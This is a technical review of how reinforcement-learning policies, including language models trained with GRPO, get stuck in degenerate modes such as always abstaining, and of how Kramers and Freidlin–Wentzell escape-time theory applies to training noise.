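# How Policies Escape Degenerate Modes in Reinforcement Learning: Metastability, Sampling Noise and Differences Between Seeds

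## What it means for a policy to be stuck

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an action or an answer, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions or answers. Sometimes training settles into a degenerate mode, a narrow, poorly rewarded pattern of behaviour that takes up nearly all of the policy's probability even though a better pattern remains possible. For example, the policy may refuse every question, skip its reasoning or repeat one answer. Because each training step relies on random samples, whether a policy escapes such a mode can depend on chance, and escape can take longer than any practical training run.

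Abstention is a convenient example. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount, 0.3 in one setting, for "I don't know". *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly treats abstention as an action that ends the answer at once for a fixed positive reward. Suppose a model can either abstain or work through the problem, and careful work gets 80% of the questions right. The average reward is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for working and 0.3 for abstaining, so a policy that always abstains gets half the reward it could.

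Abstaining would be sensible for a weaker model. At 60% accuracy, working earns only 0.2, which is less than abstaining earns, and the two earn the same at 65%. So abstaining is a degenerate mode only when the model could earn more by doing something else.

### How training moves the probabilities

A language model computes a logit, an unbounded number, for each option. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two options, the probability of one depends only on v, its logit minus the other's, and the softmax reduces to the logistic function σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses this simplification to study learning in small problems. The probability is 50% at v = 0, 1% at v = −4.6 and 0.1% at v = −6.9.

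Policy-gradient methods change the logits by updating the model's parameters. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the algorithm samples answers from the current policy and finds the direction in parameter space that would make each one more likely. It multiplies that direction by the answer's advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than a baseline. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

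Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. It samples a group of G answers, scores them all, and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

where rᵢ is the answer's reward. Take a group of eight in which seven answers abstain and one works the problem and gets it right. The mean reward is 0.39 and the standard deviation 0.23, so the working answer has an advantage of about +2.65 and each abstention −0.38. Had the one attempt been wrong, the signs would have flipped, with the same sizes. The policy is identical in both cases, yet one draw pushes it towards working and the other away. That is sampling noise. If all eight answers abstain, every reward equals the mean and nothing moves; Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three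 Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent.

These updates often add an entropy bonus and a KL penalty to the reward. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For two options it is 0.69 at an even split, 0.06 when one option has 99% of the probability, and zero when the policy always makes the same choice. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. The KL penalty reduces the reward when the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the starting model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives the penalty in one standard algorithm as a multiple of the difference between the answer's log-probability under the current policy and under the reference. Lambert notes that many training set-ups for reasoning models now omit the KL penalty.

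### A model with two modes

Most of the questions about stuck policies arise even in a model with a single parameter, v. The policy works the problem with probability p = σ(v) and otherwise takes the easy option. Working the problem earns Δ more on average, where Δ is 0.3 in the abstention example.

The average update follows in two steps. When a sampled answer worked the problem, a small increase in v raises its log-probability at the rate 1 − p. When the answer took the easy option, the rate is −p. Working turns up with probability p and the easy option with probability 1 − p, so weighting each rate by how often it occurs and by what it earns gives

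average change in v ∝ p(1 − p)Δ.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same expression for the probability of the bad mode under GRPO, with the gap in average advantage in place of Δ. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, this gap varies with p, and in small groups it can even differ from Δ in sign. The simpler version with Δ is enough to illustrate the idea, and it extends to more than two options. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), each logit moves on average in proportion to the option's probability times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the policy's average payoff. Biologists use equations of this type to model competing strategies in a population.

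The factor p makes a low-effort policy slow to change. Training can reinforce working only when working appears in the sample, which seldom happens near p = 0. Schaul and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer every time. The corresponding factor there is 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when the policy is at its worst. Reinforcement learning has the extra factor p because the policy generates its own training data.

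A policy can improve slowly without being trapped. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes gradient descent as a marble sliding through a landscape with so much friction that it never builds up speed. In the two-mode model, the height of this landscape is the negative of the average reward. The average reward is the easy reward plus pΔ, which rises whenever v rises, so the ground slopes down towards working from every starting point. The ground is almost level on the left, but it has no hills and therefore no barrier. A barrier is a hill that noise must carry a system over before average motion takes it to another basin, meaning another set of policies with a different end point.

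With a learning rate of 0.1 and Δ = 0.3, noise-free training takes about 3,600 steps to raise p from 1% to 50%, and about 34,000 steps to raise it from 0.1% to 50%.

### Plateau, trap and absorbing state

A plateau is a region, such as the one near p = 0 in the two-mode model, where training on average still moves the policy toward the better mode, but very slowly. Schaul and colleagues give a stricter, formal definition: a point where performance improves no faster than some small rate and the learning curve turns from slowing down to speeding up. By that definition, we can identify a plateau only after the run has left it. The looser definition also covers a run that starts near p = 0 and has been slow from the beginning.

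In a trap, the average update points back toward the worse policy. If training starts inside the trap's basin and has no noise, it never leaves. The policy can escape only through a run of lucky samples.

A policy in an absorbing state cannot leave it, even by chance. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, p = 0 and p = 1 are absorbing because a mode with zero probability is never sampled and so never rewarded. A softmax with finite logits never outputs an exact zero, so absorbing states are mostly a limiting case for language models, although rounding or a sampler that discards unlikely words can produce an exact zero. Even then, the state may be absorbing only under updates from one prompt, because prompts share parameters and training on other prompts can change the logits for that prompt.

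Papers describe being stuck in different ways. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) describes an irreversible "abstention trap", in which a model abstains on everything, rewards within a group no longer vary, and learning halts. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) calls a similar condition "metastable rather than absorbing". The second description fits the definitions above better, because a silent group produces no update, but the next group may contain an answer that worked. With p at 0.01% and eight answers per group, this happens about once in 1,250 groups, or about every 20 steps in a run with 64 prompts per step. The rare answer may or may not improve the policy.

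The three conditions look different on an idealised training curve. On a plateau, the reward rises slowly and then faster, and if each step averages over many samples, repeated runs from the same start begin the faster rise at about the same time. In a trap, the reward fluctuates around one level without a trend and then jumps, at a step that varies widely between runs. In an absorbing state, the curve stays flat however long training continues.

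Real reward curves seldom show this distinction. In the example that needs 34,000 steps, the average reward rises by about 0.0001 over the first 10,000, far too little to detect amid the noise in sampled rewards. If the run stopped there, the plateau would be indistinguishable from the other two cases. A sudden late jump does not prove that there was a barrier either, because progress on a plateau also depends on rare samples when p is small. The curve can even suggest improvement when the policy is getting worse. Che and colleagues consider a rule that gives zero reward for abstaining and negative reward for errors. As a model trained under this rule stops answering, its mean reward rises towards zero.

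Interventions give more telling evidence. An experimenter can hold the stuck policy fixed, draw a very large number of samples, and measure the direction of the average update. The samples deliberately include answers that work through the problem, with a correction for how often the policy would produce them. Another test is to train with the noise averaged away, which should still let a policy leave a plateau but not a trap.

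### When working pays only after practice

A model often needs practice before working earns more than abstaining, but the constant Δ used so far assumes that working earns more from the first attempt. Suppose a model is 60% accurate when it first works, and regular practice would raise that to 80%. Working then earns 0.1 less than abstaining at first and 0.3 more later. We can write this roughly as Δ(p) = −0.1 + 0.4p, where p stands in for the amount of practice. Actual skill depends on the whole history of training, not just the current p, but even this simplified form is enough to change the policy's dynamics.

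The average update is still p(1 − p)Δ(p), but it now changes sign at p = 0.25. Above that point, training makes working more likely, and practice further increases the reward for working. Below it, training makes working less likely, so a policy near p = 0 is trapped because it never gets the practice. The height of the barrier in this model is the area between Δ(p) and zero, from the current p up to 0.25. For a policy close to p = 0, that is half of 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.0125 in units of reward. The landscape is no longer the negative of the average reward, because the update includes the immediate reward for working but not the value of the skill that working builds.

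When a landscape has two basins, the end point depends on the starting point, which can be tested without waiting for an escape. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) uses this test for a reward that depends on the policy's agreement with itself. Its simulations start some policies spread out and others already collapsed, then look for the least exploration that keeps the spread-out policies from collapsing and the least that releases the collapsed ones. If these two thresholds differ, there is a range of settings in which both outcomes are stable and a policy's history determines which one occurs. Physicists call this hysteresis.

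Luck can also affect a policy before it enters any basin. A run that starts near p = 0.25 may move toward either mode within its first few updates. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026), which studies long-horizon control problems, looks for the cause of its runs' different outcomes at this early stage. Avoiding a trap at the start differs from escaping it later, but a count of final outcomes would combine the two because both runs end in the better mode.

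### What metastability adds

A metastable state, a concept from physics and chemistry, lasts a long time but eventually ends through random fluctuations. Describing a policy as metastable changes the question from whether it is stuck to how long it will stay stuck. The escape time is then a random variable.

In the simplest case, the chance of escape is the same at every step, regardless of what happened before. This chance is called the escape rate, and the mean escape time is one divided by it. Escape times vary widely between runs. If the mean is 10,000 steps, 61% of runs are still in the bad mode after 5,000 steps and 14% after 20,000. All of these runs have the same escape rate, but someone who trained for only 5,000 steps might well conclude that the mode was permanent in most runs and harmless in the rest.

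Researchers can sometimes calculate the escape rate from theory. For ordinary neural-network training, *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes noise strength to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Kramers' formula from statistical physics then relates the mean escape time to the noise strength and the barrier height.

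Applying this to policies takes some care, because the noise changes with the policy. At p = 1% in the abstention example, with the abstention reward as baseline, the random scatter of an update from a single answer is about 28 times the average update. As p falls, both shrink, but the scatter shrinks more slowly. The policy in the practice example also has no stable point at which to settle. Below p = 0.25, the average update keeps pushing p slowly towards 0, so p gets lower the longer the policy is stuck, and the chance of escape per step need not stay constant. An entropy bonus can create a stable point above p = 0, which makes the policy more like the physicist's particle in a well.

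### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Escape-rate theory can predict how the waiting time depends on barrier height and noise, provided that training noise resembles the noise in the theory. Proofs about policy gradients start from the update rule itself and hold for every run that meets their assumptions, so they can establish whether a trap exists. But they usually cover only a short list of actions with one logit each, so they don't show what happens when thousands of prompts share one network.

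Calculations on group size and entropy are narrower and more exact. They give the average update, or the chance of a silent group, for a stated p and G, but they describe only one step of training. Controlled experiments on language models test the whole run. By changing one factor at a time, they can identify a cause in the model tested, though few run long enough to distinguish a rare escape from an impossible one.

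Counting how many runs escape across different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run, comes closest to measuring the probability of escape directly, but it takes many runs. If each run had a one-in-four chance of escaping, all ten runs in an experiment would still fail to escape about 6% of the time.

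## Escape times in noisy systems: theory and tests in neural networks

The theory of escape times comes from chemistry, where a molecule can stay in one arrangement for a long time before random thermal motion carries it into another. Van 't Hoff proposed that the average wait grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier divided by the temperature, and Arrhenius later justified the rule physically. As Berglund (2011) recounts in *Kramers' law*, Eyring in 1935 and Kramers in 1940 worked out the constant that multiplies the exponential. Their argument requires only that a system's average motion returns it to rest while small random kicks disturb it, so researchers have also applied it to neural networks.

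### Kramers' rate

Take a particle in a landscape E(x) with two valleys and a hill between them. Friction is so strong that the particle never builds up speed. Its position changes according to

dx = −E′(x) dt + √(2T) dW.

Over a short time dt, the first term moves the particle downhill and the second adds a random kick with variance 2T dt, so the temperature T measures the strength of the noise.

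After a while in one valley, the particle's probability of being near x settles to a value proportional to exp(−E(x)/T). Escapes are rare because the particle is less likely to be at the hilltop than at the valley floor by a factor of exp(−ΔE/T), where ΔE is the barrier height.

The escape rate is the flow of probability over the hill divided by the probability inside the valley. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, calculate the two parts separately. Near the valley floor a, the landscape is close to a parabola with curvature E″(a), so the particle's position follows a bell curve. The total probability in the valley is the density at the floor, ρ(a), times √(2πT/E″(a)). The flow J is the same at every point on the way out, because probability leaks away slowly and does not pile up on the slope. Solving for a constant flow gives

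J = T ρ(a) exp(E(a)/T) / ∫ exp(E(x)/T) dx,

where the integral runs from the valley floor to a point beyond the hill. Nearly all of it comes from the neighbourhood of the hilltop b, where the landscape is an upside-down parabola, so the integral is about exp(E(b)/T) √(2πT/|E″(b)|). Dividing the flow by the probability in the valley cancels ρ(a) and the loose factors of T. What remains is Kramers' rate:

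k = (ω₀ω_b / 2π) exp(−ΔE/T), with ω₀ = √E″(a) and ω_b = √|E″(b)|.

In a more sharply curved valley, the particle returns to the slope more often, and on a more sharply curved hilltop, it spends less time moving back and forth between the two sides. Both effects raise the escape rate, but much less than a lower barrier or a higher temperature, which change the exponential term.

*Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (Kim, 2026) uses the landscape E(x) = (x² − 1)², which has valleys at x = −1 and x = 1 separated by a hill of height 1. The curvature is 8 at the valley floors and −4 at the hilltop, so the prefactor is √32/(2π), or about 0.90. At T = 0.2, the mean escape time, 1/k, is e⁵/0.90, or about 165 units of time. Halving the temperature to T = 0.1 squares the exponential factor and raises the mean to about 24,500.

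The formula is exact only in the limit of weak noise, but it also gives good estimates when the noise is stronger. Kim simulated the particle at temperatures from 0.22 to 0.50 and counted a crossing only when the particle was well inside the other valley. The measured rates were 0.81 to 1.30 times the predicted rates.

### Many dimensions

A neural network has many parameters, so its landscape resembles a mountain range more than a single hill. The easiest way out of a valley leads over a saddle, the lowest point on the surrounding ridge. From there the ground falls away in one direction, along the route out, and rises in all the others. The mean escape time becomes

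τ ≈ (2π/|λ₁|) √(|det H_saddle| / det H_min) exp(ΔE/T).

This is the Eyring–Kramers formula. H is the Hessian, the matrix that records the curvature in every direction, and its determinant is the product of those curvatures. λ₁ is the single negative curvature at the saddle.

The square root compares the width of the pass with the width of the valley, and a wider pass makes escape faster. If the pass is a quarter as curved as the valley in each of ten sideways directions, each direction multiplies the escape time by √(1/4) = 1/2, and together they make escape about 1,000 times faster. This factor does not depend on temperature. On a plot of log τ against 1/T, the barrier sets the slope of the line, and the prefactor only shifts the line up or down.

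According to Berglund, the formula was not fully proved until 2004. That proof covers systems whose average motion runs straight downhill and whose noise is equally strong in every direction. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the formula to systems in which the average motion also circulates. Lee and Seo (2020), in *Non-reversible Metastable Diffusions with Gibbs Invariant Measure I*, prove it for circulating systems whose long-run distribution still has the form exp(−E/T).

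### Systems without a fixed landscape

Average training updates need not point downhill on any single surface. Momentum, clipping and separate step sizes for each parameter change the updates' direction, and the noise may be stronger in some places than in others. Freidlin and Wentzell developed a theory for such systems that estimates escape times from how unlikely noise is to push the system along an escape path, rather than from the height of a hill.

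Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives the cost from the random kicks. Let b(x) be the average velocity at x, and let the noise have strength √ε σ(x), where ε is small. If the system moves with a different velocity, ẋ, the noise must supply the difference. For a whole path, the cost is

S = ½ ∫ |σ⁻¹(ẋ − b)|² dt,

and the probability of a path close to it is roughly exp(−S/ε). Following the average motion costs nothing. Moving against it costs more where the opposing drift is strong or the noise is weak.

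The quasi-potential of a point is the smallest action of any path to it from the resting state, however long the path takes, where the action measures how unlikely the noise is to produce that path. The mean escape time grows as exp(V/ε), where V is the lowest quasi-potential on the edge of the basin. For Kramers' particle, the uphill path with the least action is the downhill path in reverse, and the quasi-potential is the height. If the temperature varies along a one-dimensional path, each small rise in height is divided by the temperature at that point, and the exponent is the sum of these ratios. Escape over a low barrier can therefore take longer than escape over a higher one if the temperature along the way is lower.

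How quickly a system recovers from a small disturbance is a poor guide to how long it will stay in its current state. Yan simulates an ecosystem with two steady states, A and B. The system recovers almost twice as fast from small disturbances at B, yet it spends over 64% of its time near A. Recovery speed depends on the dynamics close to the steady state, while escape time depends on the dynamics along the whole path out. A policy that returns to a mode after a small disturbance may therefore still leave it later.

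In the long run, a system with several resting states may not spend the most time in the one that is hardest to leave, because another may be easier to reach. But long-run averages describe a system that has moved between its states many times. A training run usually ends after one escape or none, so where it ends up still depends on where it started.

Freidlin–Wentzell theory gives the exponent of the escape time but not the prefactor. Yan notes that at moderate noise the prefactor is usually the main source of disagreement with experiments. Transitions can also occur more often along a wide path than along a narrow one with lower action. For example, at the onset of turbulence in a fluid between two sliding plates, the observed transitions do not follow the path of least action.

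### Waiting times and two clusters of outcomes

The same theory explains why escape times vary so much between identical runs. Berglund's sketch of the proof treats escape as a series of attempts, dividing time into intervals long enough for the system to return to its resting state and for its earlier behavior to stop mattering. In each interval, the system escapes with the same small probability q. The chance that it has not escaped after n intervals is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−qn), and the mean wait is 1/q intervals. Day proved in 1983 that the distribution of the waiting time becomes exactly exponential as the noise goes to zero.

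If the mean escape time of a training recipe is τ steps, the share of runs that have escaped after S steps is therefore

1 − exp(−S/τ).

With τ = 10,000, this gives the shares in the earlier example. The crossing is short compared with the wait. If it takes 100 steps and the mean wait is 10,000, at most about 1% of runs are between the two modes at any moment. The final rewards therefore form two clusters with little in between, even though every run used the same recipe and had the same chance of escape.

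τ can be estimated from the number of runs that escape within a given time. If four of ten runs escape within 2,000 steps, the formula gives a mean escape time of about 3,900 steps, though the margin of error is wide with only ten runs. The estimate also assumes that luck in the first few updates did not decide the outcomes, which can be tested by training for longer. If runs are escaping at a constant rate, the share in the better cluster will keep rising, but if the early updates decided the outcomes, it will stay the same.

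Small differences in noise can change the outcome of an experiment. The table shows the results of applying Kramers' formula to the double well, with each run stopped at time 10,000.

| Temperature | Mean escape time | Share escaped by time 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.08 | 298,000 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 24,500 | 34% |
| 0.12 | 4,600 | 89% |
| 0.20 | 165 | almost 100% |

The landscape is the same at all four temperatures, but someone who tried only the two extremes might report a permanent trap at the lowest and no trap at the highest.

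The temperature may also change during a run, as when a training schedule lowers the learning rate. Kim handles this by applying Kramers' formula to the temperature at each moment, which is accurate if the temperature changes slowly relative to the time the particle takes to settle in its valley. The exponent S/τ then becomes the escape rate added up over the run. If the temperature falls steadily from 0.12 to zero by time 10,000, the share of escapes drops from 89% to about 19%. Most of those escapes happen early, so extending the low-temperature period at the end would add few more.

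Kim applies the same reasoning to networks that learn a series of tasks under a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. If every task adds the same amount to the barrier, each one reduces the escape rate by the same factor. Kim's simulations confirm this for a particle in a scaled double well, which is much simpler than a network.

### Learning rate, batch size and temperature

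In supervised learning, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of training examples. The batch gradient equals the full-dataset gradient plus sampling noise. If the gradient has variance C across individual examples, the noise in a batch of B examples has variance C/B. Each step multiplies the batch gradient by the learning rate η, so the random part of the step has variance η²C/B.

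To compare this with Kramers' particle, count time so that one unit contains 1/η steps. The average motion per unit of time is then the slope of the loss, as it is for the particle, and the noise variance per unit of time is ηC/B. Setting this equal to 2T gives

T = ηC/(2B).

The learning rate divided by the batch size therefore acts as a temperature. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate doubles the exponent, so an exponential factor of e⁵ (about 150) becomes e¹⁰ (about 22,000).

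Researchers disagree about C. If it is the same everywhere and in every direction, Kramers' formula applies directly, with the loss L as the landscape. Xie and colleagues instead assume Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to the curvature of the loss, given by its Hessian. This approximation is reasonable near a minimum when the loss is the negative log-probability of the data, because the average squared gradient then nearly equals the Hessian. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Xie and colleagues measured a correlation of up to 0.999 between the noise and the Hessian.

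Under this assumption the temperature along the escape route is ηH/(2B), where H is the size of the local curvature. Let a fraction s of the climb take place near the minimum, with curvature H_a, and the rest near the saddle, with curvature H_b. Adding up each part of the climb divided by its own temperature gives the exponential law of Xie and colleagues:

τ = (2π/|H_b|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/H_a + (1 − s)/|H_b|)].

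For a given barrier ΔL, SGD escapes a sharp minimum exponentially faster than a flat one, because the noise is stronger in the sharp minimum. Xie and colleagues tested the law on a ten-dimensional mathematical function and on small networks trained on four datasets, repeating each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape rate varied linearly with batch size, inverse learning rate and inverse sharpness. The escapes took between 50 and 100,000 steps.

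Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, keep Gaussian noise but make its variance proportional to the loss as well as the curvature. They derive this for squared-error loss, where each example's gradient is its error times the gradient of the network's output. Averaging the squares brings in the average squared error, which is twice the loss. The temperature is now ηhL/B, where h is the curvature at the minimum, so it rises as the network climbs. Each small rise in loss counts for less when the loss is already high, and the total depends on the ratio of the two losses:

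escape rate ∝ (L_saddle / L_min)^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2).

Here n is the number of directions in which the minimum has substantial curvature. The assumption can greatly change the predicted escape time. For example, suppose one barrier rises from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0.01 to 0.11. Both have height 0.1, so with equal curvatures the exponential law predicts the same escape time for both. If the exponent in the power law is −5, the first barrier slows escape by a factor of 32 and the second by a factor of about 160,000. A minimum with zero loss has no noise, so SGD never leaves it.

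Mori and colleagues found noise roughly proportional to the loss late in the training of two image classifiers. They tested the escape formula less directly, by measuring how long the loss took to exceed a chosen threshold, because a real barrier crossing is hard to identify. One test used a linear regression, whose landscape had no barrier. The other used a network with ten hidden units, and they set n to 9 to match the data, close to their rough estimate of 10 from the Hessian. The results support the account of how noise pushes a network uphill, but they do not show that the network then settled in another basin.

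The two laws are more similar than their names suggest. Under both, log τ is linear in B/η, so an experiment that varies only the learning rate or batch size cannot distinguish them. They differ in how τ depends on the losses at the minimum and saddle.

Both derivations treat training as continuous motion, which requires small steps. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2021) drops that requirement. At a minimum with curvature H, a noise-free step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηH. When ηH is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots the bottom but still ends closer to it. Above 2, the step ends farther away than it began, so the run leaves the minimum even without noise. Below 2, discrete steps make the network's fluctuations larger than the continuous theory predicts, with twice the predicted variance at ηH = 1.

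For the escape rate, Liu and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, assume that noise is proportional to curvature. Their correction multiplies the valley's part of the exponent by 1 − ηH_a/2, which halves it at ηH_a = 1. They tested the continuous and corrected laws by multiplying the whole loss by a scale factor. Under the continuous law, the escape rate divided by the saddle's curvature should stay the same, because the barrier and the curvature grow by the same factor. In the experiment this ratio rose, as the corrected law predicts, although the predicted curve needed a fitted constant to match the measurements. The continuous law was accurate only when the scale factor was small.

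Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-stationary Regime*, address a different weakness of the Kramers derivation, its assumption that the network has had time to settle into a steady distribution inside its valley. Large networks may not do this. Using Freidlin–Wentzell theory with Gaussian noise, they again find an escape time exponential in B/η, but their exponent contains the inverse square root of the sharpness. The formula in Yan's review gives the inverse sharpness, as does the law of Xie and colleagues.

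In 2019, Şimşekli and colleagues questioned the assumption that gradient noise is Gaussian. They argued that it has heavy tails, meaning that very large kicks are much more common than under a bell curve. A single kick could then carry a network out of a valley, so the valley's width would matter more than the height of its walls. Xie and colleagues attributed the disagreement to how the noise was measured. Şimşekli and colleagues had pooled the gradients of all parameters as if they came from one distribution. Xie and colleagues also saw heavy tails when they measured the noise this way, but it looked Gaussian when they compared different batches, at least for batches of more than 16 examples. They tested image classifiers, and their results don't settle the question for very small batches.

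### Trapping a network on purpose

Most of these tests date from 2020 and 2021. In a 2026 experiment, reported in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner returned to the prediction that the laws share, using a trap whose origin was known. They studied grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on test data long after its performance on the training data has levelled off. They propose that a grokking network stays in a metastable state until sampling noise carries it over a barrier.

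The network has three layers of weights, 170 parameters and no nonlinear activation, so its layers together act as a single matrix. The data contain two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, creates the barrier. The network's response to a feature, λ, is the product of one weight from each layer. If the three weights are equal, each is λ^(1/3), and the penalty, which is proportional to the sum of their squares, grows as λ^(2/3). This rises very steeply near zero, so a slight response to a feature raises the penalty more than it lowers the error.

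Above a certain penalty strength, the network cannot retain the weaker feature. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network just above this threshold, at 0.361, so that it lost the feature. They then lowered the penalty to 0.32, where the network could either use the feature or not, and continued training with a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64 from a set of 512 examples.

At this setting, a randomly initialised network learned both features within about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. The trapped network had only one feature for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the other. A network that began with neither feature needed more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first and over 10,000 to learn both. Each experiment used 50 seeds. The penalty, data and learning rate were the same in all three cases, so the starting point must account for the delay.

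A long delay could still come from a plateau rather than a barrier. To test for a barrier, Ersoy and Wiesner trained from the one-feature state at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005 and averaged the escape time over 50 seeds at each rate. Kramers' formula predicts a straight line when log escape time is plotted against batch size divided by learning rate. The five points fitted a line with R² = 0.991 (1 is a perfect fit).

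This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lower learning rate slows all movement, including movement across a plateau. If there were no barrier and the escape time in epochs grew in proportion to 1/η, a straight line through the same five learning rates would still have an R² of about 0.91. The batch size stayed at 64, so the experiment varied only the learning rate in the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Training from the trapped state with all 512 examples in every batch would be a more direct test for a barrier, because it would remove the noise. The spread of escape times over the 50 seeds could provide another test, because exponential waiting times have a standard deviation equal to their mean.

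The barrier height is a further difficulty. Ersoy and Wiesner calculate about 0.003 along the easiest route out, but the slope of their fitted line implies 0.15 ± 0.05, roughly 50 times as much. They attribute the gap to the other 169 dimensions, arguing that a tightly curved valley and a broad saddle raise the effective barrier.

The Eyring–Kramers formula does not support that explanation. A broad saddle makes escape faster, so the correction has the wrong sign. The correction also changes only the prefactor, which shifts the line without changing its slope. The calculated barrier height is doubtful too. With the stated penalty and feature strength, the formula in the paper's appendix gives a barrier of about 0.03, which would reduce the gap to a factor of five. By the same formula, the weaker feature contributes more loss when the network uses it (0.340) than when the network ignores it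 (0.320), although the paper treats the two-feature state as the better one.

The conversion from learning rate to temperature may explain part of the remaining gap. Ersoy and Wiesner estimate the noise from its total over all parameters, but only noise along the escape route helps the network cross the barrier. If the noise is weaker in that direction, the true temperature is lower than they assume, and the fitted barrier is too high.

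Ersoy and Wiesner also produced a curve that looks more like ordinary grokking. They trained the one-feature network on only 25 examples with a much weaker penalty, and after about 1,500 epochs the test error fell sharply towards the training error. The stated batch size was again 64, so unless the sampling allowed repeats, every batch would include all 25 examples and there would be no batch noise to drive an escape. The delay may well be a plateau. Zhang and colleagues, whom Ersoy and Wiesner cite, found no barrier of the kind an earlier theory proposed and suggested that grokking is a slow relaxation like that of glass.

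The experiments show that a network's history can delay its learning by thousands of epochs. They give some support to noise-driven escape as the cause, but the barrier heights are too uncertain to confirm Kramers' formula quantitatively.

### When a policy generates its own data

All these network experiments used a fixed dataset, so the landscape stayed the same throughout training and the noise came only from which examples were in each batch. In reinforcement learning, every update changes the data for the next. Farid makes a similar point about models trained on their own text, where the generated text changes the weights, although researchers usually treat generation as a fast process that runs while the weights are fixed. Farid found an Arrhenius law in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, but for a different kind of escape, in which a model with frozen weights breaks out of a repetition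 loop while generating text.

The noise in a policy-gradient update also has a different structure. The advantage multiplies each answer's gradient, so the variance of the noise depends on the squared advantage, while the curvature of the average reward depends on the advantage itself, including its sign. The law of Xie and colleagues requires the variance and the curvature to be proportional, but there is no general reason for them to be so here. The noise studied by Mori and colleagues is a closer match because it changes with the state of the network. But it fades as the network approaches a perfect fit, whereas a policy's sampling noise fades as the policy becomes deterministic, even if the policy is repeating a bad answer.

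In supervised learning, a larger batch averages out noise and so lowers the temperature. In reinforcement learning, it also makes a rare, better answer more likely to appear in the batch. If the policy works through the problem in 0.1% of its answers, a batch of 64 contains at least one such answer in 6% of steps, and a batch of 1,024 does in 64%.

When answers are this rare, most steps carry no useful signal and an occasional step produces a large jump. A Gaussian distribution describes this noise poorly, even when the batch size is well above 16. Yan points out that in systems driven by discrete random events, the Gaussian approximation underestimates the probability of fast excursions. An escape time calculated from the variance of a policy's updates could therefore be much too long.

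The argument from repeated attempts still holds despite most of these differences. It requires the system to return to roughly the same condition between attempts, but it does not require Gaussian noise or a fixed landscape. A policy that abstains more and more often does not return to the same condition. In the earlier example where working is rewarded only after practice, the average update makes the probability of working fall roughly as one over the number of steps. If escape requires two working answers close together, its chance per step falls roughly as the square of that. Suppose the chance starts at 1 in 10,000 and drops to a quarter of that after 5,000 steps. Over an unlimited run, the chances add up to only 0.5, so about 39% of runs ever escape, even though escape is possible at every step.

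## Proofs for exact gradients: slow plateaus and true traps

Theorists replace the sampled update with its exact average to study what slows or traps a policy when there is no sampling noise. A real algorithm would get this average only from an infinitely large batch. With exact updates, the starting policy determines the whole run.

### The length of a plateau

The two-mode model has an exact solution. The logit difference v rises at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A small rise in v raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

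dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²Δ.

The factor p now enters twice, because a given change in the logit also barely moves a probability that is already close to zero. Starting from p₀, the policy reaches 50% after

t = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / Δ,

which is about 1/(p₀Δ) when p₀ is small.

The natural policy gradient removes one of the two factors by dividing the update by a measure of how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. In the two-mode model this measure is p(1 − p), so v rises at the constant rate Δ and the time falls to ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/Δ. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct answers supplied in advance, raises v at the rate 1 − p, so it takes about 1 + ln(1/p₀), regardless of Δ.

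The table gives the time to reach 50% when Δ = 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of steps is ten times as large.

| Starting probability of working | Policy gradient | Natural gradient | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| 1% | 216 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2,026 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.01% | 20,035 | 18 | 10 |

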